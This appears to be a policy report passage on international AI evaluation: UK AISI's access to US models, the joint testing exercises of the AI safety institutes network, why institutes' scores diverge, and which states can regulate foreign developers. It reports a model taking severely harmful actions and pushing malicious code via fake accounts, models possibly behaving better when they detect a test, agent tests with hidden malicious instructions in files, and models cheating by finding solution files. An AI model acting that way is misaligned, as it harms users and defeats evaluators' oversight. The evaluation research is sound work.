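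Anthropic believed it had reduced the fault that UK AISI had just found. In the company's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, though Anthropic cautioned that the simulations do not predict real-world behavior. UK AISI was well placed to check for an improvement because it had seen the original behavior in its own tests, but it could not do so before release.

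The British government avoided criticizing Anthropic. The Cabinet Office said UK AISI still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says officials privately feared that American developers were turning protectionist. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the omission a "worrying precedent" and said UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right about capacity, the United States also loses useful evidence when it keeps Britain out.

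On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners. The administration had given much the same reason in June. A model that is good at finding software flaws may find them in American government systems, and the government wants to fix them before more people can use the model. This is a reasonable argument for limiting a wide release, but a weaker one for keeping the model from a small team of testers in an allied government, whose work may help to find the dangers.

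The same official also said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier, unless US agencies had already finished with that model. The link to Mythos 5.1 is also uncertain. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says that a White House order led Anthropic to restrict the model. Anthropic had said only that it was coordinating with the government to expand access, and had not publicly explained why UK AISI was left out.

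By the time the request became public, the companies had already launched three more models. These were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on September 22 (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). UK AISI could still use them as a customer, but it had missed the chance to affect their safeguards before launch.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately, and on October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its position. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give UK AISI early access without angering the administration. Butcher listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the companies concerned. Narayan planned to argue in a speech the next day that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, so Britain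 had regained access without adopting the American view of regulation.

There is no sign in these reports that Britain received a lasting guarantee. After the June shutdown, the University of Surrey had recommended that mid-sized countries negotiate access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected further restrictions and called any British strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The October reversal is some evidence against his view, but it came only a few weeks after the dispute began and could be undone as quickly.

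UK AISI's later publications don't show how much access it regained. It published its study of GPT-6 Astra on September 28, when the model was already public, and a further analysis of the July incident on October 23. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved them, or they may have recognized that they were in a test. In the second case, the improvement might not carry over to real use.

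As of November 25, UK AISI had published nothing on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the main American releases that month. It may have tested them without saying so; it withheld its biology findings in 2024.

### What a home state can control

For a home state, a request like the one in September has advantages over an export ban. It does not shut down a commercial product or give customers a directive to challenge in court. It also lets the home state decide the order in which governments see a model, and a review can be much less useful to governments that see it late.

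Suppose an American company finishes a model 37 days before its planned release. If it immediately gives the model to both the US and British governments, each has 37 days. If the US government first takes the full 30 days, UK AISI has one week. The work on Fable 5 suggests that a week can be enough to find jailbreaks, since UK AISI found a simple one within hours and a stronger one after two more days. But in the o1 evaluation, the institutes had to repair their tests and run everything again, and a week might not be enough for that. The company could delay its release to give Britain more time, but the order doesn't require it to.

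Another institute could rerun ExploitBench on Kimi K3 to check the 32% score, but it could not rerun the National Security Agency's benchmark, which is classified. If the agency told Canada that a model had fallen below the threshold, Canadian officials would not know how hard the tasks were or where the threshold lay. They would also learn nothing about biological risks, because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities.

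Keeping the benchmark secret has benefits. A published test could end up in a model's training data, and it would show adversaries which abilities the agency considers dangerous. As a compromise, the Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centers as outside assessors. These centers already work with the agency and do not depend on AI companies for money. They would help catch mistakes, but they would still be American. Britain might get a private look at the benchmark through its close intelligence ties with the United States, but Kenya probably would not.

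Some critics want governments to make independent testing mandatory. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued for this after the Mythos 5.1 decision, saying that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth". Under such a law in Britain, a company could no longer refuse a test and still sell its model there. The company would still need American permission for the test, however. If the US government banned it, the company would have to break American law, break British law or keep the model out of Britain.

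## What the international network does and whether its members' tests agree

A government with access to a foreign model can test it, but other governments must then decide how far to trust the results. Institutes work on that problem together mainly through the Network, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, where Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are based, is not a member.

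The members first met in San Francisco on November 20 and 21, 2024. According to *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, they were building on the Seoul Statement of Intent, a declaration on scientific cooperation from a summit that May. Members compare methods, run joint tests and publish advice. The Network has no legal power, so it cannot make a developer hand over a model or make one member accept another's findings. In 2024 the European Commission described a more ambitious goal, to "eventually reach a state of complementary testing among network members". That presumably means dividing up the work and relying on one another's results.

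In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's evolving priorities and the need for measurement to keep pace with the technology, and says public trust is vital to the adoption of AI. It does not explain why the network dropped the word "safety", a change noted in the headline of MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. Britain and the United States had both removed the word from their own institutes' names earlier that year, so politics probably played some part in the decision.

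The Network never set safety requirements, so the new name describes its work more accurately. One objection is that measurement is only a means, and scientists can become very good at estimating how often a model answers correctly without asking which answers would put people in danger. Governments that disagree about regulation may still agree about statistics, though they do not all have the same reasons for taking part. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the American center's aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

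### The three joint exercises

The Network has published three joint testing exercises, all from before the change of name. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for a later one and had found none by October 2026. (Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 on their own, outside this series.)

| Published | Leaders | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
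| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading comprehension, ability in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages; cyber |
| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Unnamed | AI agents: fraud, leaks of sensitive information, cyber |

The first exercise was a pilot. Its three leaders tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems. SQuAD2.0 has questions about short passages, some of which the passage does not answer, to find out whether the model will make something up. The institutes knew that good models already scored near the top on both. They wanted to compare procedures, so easy tests were good enough. The results appear in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving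 International Testing of Foundation Models*:

| Benchmark | United States | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, % correct | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 |
| SQuAD2.0, F1 score | 82.7 ± 0.3 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 77.5 |

The F1 score combines precision (how much of what the model answered was right) with recall (how much of the right answer it gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

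If a government had required an F1 score of 80, the same model would have passed in the United States and failed in the other two countries. Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. All the worked examples in the prompts were in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

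The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards hold up outside English. Members translated a set of 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks, though only part of the set for some languages. Singapore then ran the tests in all ten languages. Another AI model graded the answers, and people from the institutes checked the grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on average 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, without identifying which model was which. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and protection against jailbreaks was weakest. On privacy, English unexpectedly scored lower than the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

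Britain also ran Mistral Large on two cyber benchmarks, Cybench and an internal French one. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) draws lessons about method from these runs but gives no scores.

In the third exercise, members tested agents. The part on fraud and leaks gave each of two agents 156 tasks per language, using simulated tools. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other.

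These rates are hard to interpret as measures of safety because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to carry it out. Both agents did better in Farsi than in English when the user was innocent. The Canadian team that analyzed those results thinks the agents were worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves. A regulator that looked only at the pass rate might wrongly conclude that the agents had better safeguards in Farsi.

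Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the cyber tests, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms. They used Cybench, which was also used in the o1 evaluation, and InterCode, an easier set of 79 tasks. In one set of baseline runs, the better of two open models solved 67.5% of the InterCode tasks and 10.5% of the Cybench tasks. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than anything else the institutes varied.

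Members first released the full reports on the second and third exercises in mid-2025, as Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* shows, and reissued them as research papers in January 2026. From these and the pilot report, Adan and colleagues worked out who had done what. The leading institutes ran the models every time, but the reports record no model runs by Kenya or Canada. Kenya wrote ten new fraud and phishing tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. The United States took no recorded part in that exercise. The reports may leave out some of the smaller members' work, and Canada and Kenya may have preferred these roles. Still, most of the comparisons between countries compare translations and human judgments. The pilot, in which three teams ran the same two benchmarks on the same model, is the clearest test of whether institutes get the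 same results.

### How two teams get different scores

If Canada and Singapore run the same benchmark on the same open-weight model, their results can still differ when they use different hosting providers. Some providers round off the model's weights to save memory (quantization) or limit it to shorter texts, so two providers may serve nominally the same model with noticeably different abilities.

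Teams that work in different languages also need translations, which can change what a question tests. Canada's team, for example, translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was supposed to tempt the model into violating the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt couldn't test for a violation. When the tests involve agents, translators also have to deal with software. If they translate a name in the task but not in the tool that looks it up, the tool may fail, and the failure is counted against the agent. In the Hindi version, Singapore replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, which was sensible but made the task slightly different.

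The teams also prompted the model differently. On SQuAD2.0, Britain and Singapore gave it basic instructions, while the American team had it reason step by step and spent extra time refining more detailed instructions. The model scored 9.4 points higher in the American test than in the British one. The three tests differed in more than their instructions, since Singapore also included four worked examples and the others included none.

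The choice of worked examples may also have affected the GSM8K scores. All three teams used eight examples, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Those two teams' final scores were almost identical, while the British team's was 1.6 points below the American team's. If the ± figures are standard errors, the standard error of that difference is roughly √(0.5² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.8 points, so the gap is about twice what chance would typically produce. The report does not establish whether Britain's choice of examples caused the gap.

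More elaborate prompts do not always help. In the InterCode tests, one model's score fell from 67.5% to 62.0% when the institutes added reasoning instructions. The drop may be noise, since a broader statistical analysis found no significant effect from the prompts.

Sampling settings control how a model picks each piece of its answer. The best known is temperature, which makes the choice more random when raised. On InterCode, Model E's average score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. The agent tried a much wider variety of commands, but many were unproductive. Model F was less sensitive, perhaps because two other settings already stopped it from choosing very unlikely words. South Korea varied the temperature of a third model in the fraud and leak tests and found no significant effect. So even if two institutes use the same temperature, their tests may favor some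 models over others.

The report on these tests also contains a mistake. Seah and colleagues attribute the drop to Model E in their detailed analysis but to Model F in their list of key findings. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, the short public account, has the same reversal. A foreign regulator who read only one of these summaries would be misinformed about both models.

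The software around an agent also affects its results. When the institutes removed the tool for running Python code, both models usually worked around this, and their scores fell only a little. But on InterCode, Model E used about 13 times as many tokens (the small units of text that models process) and Model F 120 times as many. A team with a tight token limit might have recorded many of those runs as failures. Raising an already generous limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference.

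Some failures came mostly from faults in the test setup. One InterCode prompt told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. In another task, the agent could not download a file that anyone with a web browser could download. A keyword search suggested that problems with the test environment had come up in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Those attempts might have failed anyway, but the scores probably understate what the models could do.

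Software has to find the final answer in the model's text. On GSM8K, the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a number. If the length limit cuts off the reasoning, or the software picks up the wrong number, a correct solution counts as an error. Such differences explained most of Singapore's low first score. Its error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8% after the correction, so about six in ten of the original errors came from the test rather than the model.

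Judging whether a response is safe is much harder than grading a numerical answer. In the second exercise, the AI grader disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Often the model had begun with a warning and then given harmful information, and the grader marked the response acceptable because of the warning.

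Grading agents was harder still. According to the UK AI Security Institute, two AI graders disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and in up to 41% for the worst combination of grader and language. The graders were usually more lenient than the reviewers, but both were stricter in Mandarin. Two institutes could therefore report different safety rates from identical records of an agent's actions because they used different graders. Human reviewers are not a perfect standard either, since they disagreed with one another about questions such as whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it.

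Finally, the teams have to choose how to combine many attempts into one score, and that choice decided whether o1 led or trailed on MLAgentBench. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks in some of its ten attempts but not in others. Canada would give those 45 tasks full credit if it counted any single success, while Singapore would give them only partial credit if it averaged over attempts.

Some of these differences come from mistakes, which institutes can find by showing each other their code and records, as the three teams did with GSM8K. Others come from legitimate choices. The high American score on SQuAD2.0 indicates what the model can do with careful prompting, while the British score may be closer to what an ordinary user would get. Institutes have to agree in advance which of the two they want to measure. They did so for the cyber tests in the second exercise and spent less time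 reviewing the results.

Members' results can agree and still be wrong. If all ten members ran InterCode with the wrong file name, they would all tend to underestimate the model in the same way. A second institute that writes its own tasks is more likely to catch such a problem, but the two institutes' scores are then hard to compare, as with o1.

### What members agreed on in 2026

In February 2026, the Network published eight areas of consensus and five open questions, which had come out of the San Diego meeting. UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out. Members agreed that evaluators should:

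- decide what an evaluation is for before they design it;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- match the test conditions to the purpose, whether that is to find the model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use;
- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists;
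- state how uncertain the results are and design tests that carry over to real use;
- consider different languages and cultures.

These principles are sound but general enough that the British and American teams could have followed all of them and still reported SQuAD2.0 scores nine points apart. NIST called the consensus preliminary and noted that it reflected much of the American center's existing work.

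Members and industry representatives had not settled whether evaluations should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the ability under test could lead to real harm. They were also undecided about what to prioritize with limited resources, how much to publish, and how to test whole AI systems. A template for reports could be useful, but the participants did not agree on how flexible it should be. The template would be important for recognition because a regulator can process foreign reports much more easily if they always contain the same information in the same place.

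The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed with more detailed guidance in July. *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, including private companies, that use existing tests with automatic grading. It builds on draft American guidance, NIST AI 800-2, and UK AISI expects it to make evaluations easier to compare.

Evaluators should first define what they want to measure and explain why a given benchmark measures it. They should consider whether the benchmark is too easy to separate strong models, and whether its questions may have appeared in the models' training data. When comparing models, they should always grade them the same way, but the prompts may differ, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weaker than it is. This solves part of the SQuAD2.0 problem in principle, but evaluators still have to decide how much effort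 to put into the prompts.

The Network also asks evaluators to tune their prompts on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another, since otherwise they may fit the prompts to the test. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On Cybench, which has 40 tasks, that would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score. At a score of 45%, the standard error with ten tasks is about 16 percentage points, twice as large as with all 40. The Network acknowledges that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions usually matters more.

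Evaluators should keep complete records of the model's inputs and outputs and of the grader's decisions. They should also record the model version, the provider, the exact code, the settings, and whether the safeguards were on. With these records, a foreign institute could have traced Singapore's GSM8K problem without rerunning the test.

The results then need checking for several faults:

- The model may have cheated, for example by looking up the answers online or finding a solution file that someone left in the test environment.
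- It may have noticed that it was in a test and behaved differently. Evaluators should report any sign of this, though a model that does not mention it may still have noticed.
- The host may have served a weakened version. Evaluators should compare early results with the developer's own scores or other published ones and investigate large gaps.
- An AI grader may be unreliable, so evaluators should compare its decisions with human judgments on a representative sample.

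Comparing results with the developer's scores is useful for catching technical faults, but an evaluator who looks for errors only when the two differ will tend to move toward the developer's number. The Network sets no maximum rate of disagreement between AI graders and people. A grader that is wrong in 5% of cases and one that is wrong in 28% could both go through the recommended check, and the evaluator would decide whether either was good enough.

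The guidance leaves out most of the tests that matter for severe risks, including attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and tests of a model's tendency to misbehave. To apply OpenAI's biological threshold, for instance, an institute would have to measure how much the model helps a novice, which requires one of the excluded studies. The guidance covers agents only in part and refers readers elsewhere for the details. Members plan further guidance with particular attention to agents.

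### What another government could accept

If Singapore tested an American model on a multiple-choice chemistry benchmark, followed the guidance in full and sent the report to Canada, Canadian officials could check the settings, look for the usual faults and estimate how precise the score is. If they were satisfied, they could skip running the test themselves. Canada would then be relying on fairly narrow but useful evidence, and the Network's work has made such reliance more practical.

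They could not tell from the report whether the model was safe enough for Canada, because the Network has no common pass mark and its guidance explicitly excludes the interpretation of results. The report on the second exercise carries much the same disclaimer as the US–UK reports of 2024. Even if Singapore had set its own pass mark, Canada would have no duty to adopt it or to accept the score, because all of the Network's recommendations are voluntary.

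Canada would also have no official assurance that Singapore's institute was competent. In a system of peer assessment, experts from other members would visit the institute, inspect its equipment and records, watch it work, and report on whether it met a common standard. Neither the guidance nor the joint exercises provide for this. The pilot came closest, because the three teams reviewed one another's code and transcripts, but they did so to explain a few scores and certified no one. Singapore would have even less evidence for judging a report from Canada, since the joint exercises record no model runs by the Canadian institute.

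The records would be hardest to check for the most dangerous subjects. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible but would withhold sensitive biological, chemical and cyber test material. If Singapore withheld its questions too, Canadian officials would have to trust the institute that wrote them and find another way to judge whether it deserved that trust.

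## Which state could approve a foreign developer's protocol

Canada could avoid depending on Singapore's report by demanding answers from the developer. Whether that would work depends on jurisdiction, a state's legal authority over a person, company or event. International law treats making rules differently from enforcing them. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice left states wide freedom to apply their laws to conduct abroad, but held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Canada's parliament could therefore pass a law requiring OpenAI to submit its safety protocol for approval, but Canadian inspectors would need US permission to enter OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and check that the company was following it.

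### Four grounds for authority

The state that hosts a developer's legal seat and managers has the strongest claim. With the right statute, American officials could question OpenAI's staff, demand internal records, test a model during training, and order the company to change the model or stop work on it. They could enforce these powers with fines and court orders because the company's decision-makers are within their jurisdiction. They could also keep the model from foreign customers, as the export directive of June 2026 did. They could not make another country accept the model or recover weights that others had already downloaded.

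A developer's computers may be in another country. If an American company trained a model in a Norwegian data center, Norway could inspect the building, seize the machines or cut off the power. This control is powerful but clumsy. The company might have a second copy of the weights at home, and the engineers who understand the model might never have been to Norway. For its next model, the company could rent computers in another country, which is much easier than moving its headquarters.

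A state where the developer offers its model can set conditions on its business there. It can ask for documents, access for testers, changes to the product and a local representative, and it can order the company to leave the market. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, then restored it about four weeks later with more privacy information and an age check. Users elsewhere kept their access. In January 2025, the same authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority rejected this and ordered a block. However, a company with no office or assets in a country has much less to lose by ignoring such an order.

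The last ground is harm. If an attacker used an American model to shut down a hospital in Nairobi, a Kenyan court might hear a claim against the developer even if the developer had no customers in Kenya. To collect damages, the hospital would probably need an American court to enforce the judgment. The threat of a lawsuit gives the developer a reason to be careful, but it does not let Kenya examine the protocol beforehand.

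### What existing laws let officials do

An official might only receive a protocol, might assess whether it is good enough, or might have to approve it before the developer can go ahead. The table classifies the main laws this way, as of December 2026.

| Law | Status | When it covers a foreign developer | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | The developer places a model on the EU market | Assess the protocol, require changes or withdrawal |
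| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Its conduct abroad affects Korea's market or users | Receive safety results, investigate, order corrections |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | It trains a frontier model; the definition has no nationality test | Receive reports, sue a developer that breaks its own protocol |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | It develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York | Register large developers, receive reports |
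| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | It meets the law's definition of a large frontier developer | Receive reports; independent auditors check developers from 2028 |
| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | It offers a service to the public in mainland China | Approve the service in practice, mainly on its content |
| United Kingdom | No statute on frontier models | Not applicable | Test by agreement only |

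The EU's law gives officials the most power over how a foreign developer handles severe risks. Under Article 2 of the AI Act, a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must comply wherever it is based, even if it serves Europeans from American computers. A developer from outside the EU must first appoint an authorized representative there to keep the technical documents and answer the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and inform the Office. The representative gives officials a contact inside the EU but has no control over the model.

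In the EU, developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Those that have signed the EU's code of practice also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their protocol. The Office can demand further documents and run its own evaluation, either through the model's ordinary software interface or with deeper access, including to source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU, but a developer does not need permission before release.

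Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission come close to approving a protocol. Before requiring any measures, the Commission can open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would address a severe risk, the Commission may make them legally binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. OpenAI might promise, for example, not to offer Europeans a model above a certain threshold of cyber capability without specified safeguards. The Commission could then make that part of the foreign company's protocol enforceable. The decision would cover only the risk under discussion, and OpenAI could still follow different rules in Korea.

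South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similarly long reach but weaker sanctions. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must name a domestic representative and are responsible for that representative's failures. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The minister can demand documents, investigate a suspected violation and order a correction. The maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. For a company of OpenAI's size, a public dispute with the Korean government would probably matter more than the fine.

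California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it has the practical advantages of a home state even though it is only part of a country. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a protocol and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. No official decides whether the protocol is strict enough, so a company could write a weak one and follow it. That may change, since California unveiled proposals in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

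China's 2023 rules on generative AI come closest to requiring approval. A company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The rules call this a filing, but officials examine the service, and the company cannot properly launch it until they accept the filing. The review concentrates on training data and forbidden content, so a developer could pass it without showing that it has a good plan for preventing biological attacks or loss of control. The authorities can arrange for foreign services that break the rules to be blocked.

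Britain has a leading institute, UK AISI, but no law requiring frontier developers to show their protocols to anyone. Its privacy and online safety regulators can act against foreign companies over particular harms, but neither they nor UK AISI can reject a protocol for doing too little about severe risks.

### The proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models either, but its government already influences releases. In July 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Center for American Progress argues that June's export controls turned a supposedly voluntary review into de facto licensing. By early December, a White House group called the SI Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety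 auditors by the end of the month.

Three bills would put federal power on a firmer legal basis. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3, is the only one of the three with a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the testing. If Congress passed it, the United States would for the first time issue approvals that a country such as Britain could choose to recognize. These approvals would cover models rather than protocols, so a developer with a weak protocol might still get approval for a model that happened to test well, unless the regulator examined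 both.

The November revision of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, but the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) shows in detail how a law with such standards might deal with protocols. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements, and each large developer would write, publish and follow its own protocol. An independent auditor would check compliance every year. For the very largest developers, a licensed verification organization would also assess whether the protocol and the company's practices were adequate.

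The Under Secretary would license these organizations and would have to find every part of their testing plans adequate. The government would therefore approve the assessors instead of the protocol, so a small agency could supervise a few assessors rather than read every new version of every protocol. But two licensed assessors might apply different standards, and a foreign government that recognized the result would have to trust both the American regulator and the private assessor it had licensed.

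The bill's standard would also be hard for a foreign government to accept without further review. Under that standard, risk reduction is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The definition of catastrophic risk includes the death or serious injury of more than 50 people and does not require them to be Americans. But an American assessor may count large benefits to the American economy, while Kenya would share the risk of a cyberattack and perhaps little of the gain.

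The third bill, the SAFE AI Act, would involve the government most directly in the companies' work. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before either public release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the bill would include civil penalties. Most measures would take effect after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues, but the emergency power to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

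The July FRONTIER text is the clearest of these bills on foreign developers. It covers any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a sufficiently large model, and Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) repeats this definition. A Chinese company that sold its model to Americans would therefore fall under the bill on the same terms as OpenAI. However, the duties increase with revenue and spending, and the independent assessment applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, probably earns too little to meet that threshold.

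Hashim and colleagues do not discuss foreign developers in their comparison. MONITOR and SAFE would presumably need to cover foreign models offered in the United States, since requiring a license only of American companies would give their foreign competitors an advantage. But SAFE's main tool, placing evaluators inside companies, would not work well abroad. The Commerce Department could place evaluators inside OpenAI, but it would need China's consent to place them in Moonshot's Beijing offices. If Moonshot refused, the department could at most keep Moonshot's services out of the American market.

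Other proposals would divide power differently. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a September draft that would have combined a legal duty of care with a power to block models, and overridden state AI laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes another proposal, in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. Developers could release their models if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule's strength would depend on CAISI's staffing. Foreign models would add to CAISI's workload, and it would have less experience with their developers.

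None of these bills is likely to become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. President Trump could still veto a bill, and SAFE was the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

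### An American model in Europe, Britain and Korea

Suppose an American developer runs a new model on computers in Virginia and sells access in the EU, Britain and South Korea. The developer has followed its protocol, but officials in all four places think the safeguards against cyberattacks are too weak.

The US government could stop the model everywhere. Under present law, the Commerce Department could try to require an export license and then refuse to grant it, though courts might reject its theory that remote use is an export. Under MONITOR, the regulator could refuse approval before release, but the effect on Korean customers would depend on how the law defined release. The July FRONTIER text defines deployment as making a model available to third parties in "interstate or foreign commerce", which would include sales from Virginia to Seoul.

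The developer does not have to ask the EU for approval, so the EU could not refuse it in advance. The AI Office could evaluate the model after launch, and the Commission could require stronger safeguards or withdrawal. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, which is enough to make most developers negotiate. If the developer withdrew from the EU anyway, British and Korean customers could keep using the model.

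Korea's minister could investigate whether the company had met its duty to manage risks and order it to correct a violation. If the company had done the required work but accepted more risk than the minister liked, the legal basis for an order would be much less certain. In Britain, UK AISI could report the weakness to the company and to other parts of the government, but no official could refuse approval. British ministers would have to persuade the company or the US government, or ask Parliament for a new law.

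Moving the computers to Ireland would change little. The EU would gain access to the building and machines, but it already has authority over the model because the company offers it to Europeans. The American government would still control the company.

### A Chinese model with downloadable weights

Suppose Moonshot prepares a successor to Kimi K3 and plans to post the weights on Hugging Face, an American website for sharing AI models. Only China could reliably stop the release in advance. Its filing rules cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that companies don't offer to that public, so posting weights for foreigners probably doesn't require a filing. But China restricts exports of some AI technologies, and a Chinese company would be unwise to defy a direct order from its government.

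The EU AI Act can apply to models that companies give away. It exempts many open models from some duties, including appointing a representative, but not models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. If the new Kimi were in that category, Moonshot would have much the same risk-management duties in the EU as OpenAI. The Commission could require Moonshot to withdraw the model and fine it for refusing, but might never collect the fine if the company had no European assets. Putting pressure on Hugging Face and on cloud companies that host the model would probably be more effective, though people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

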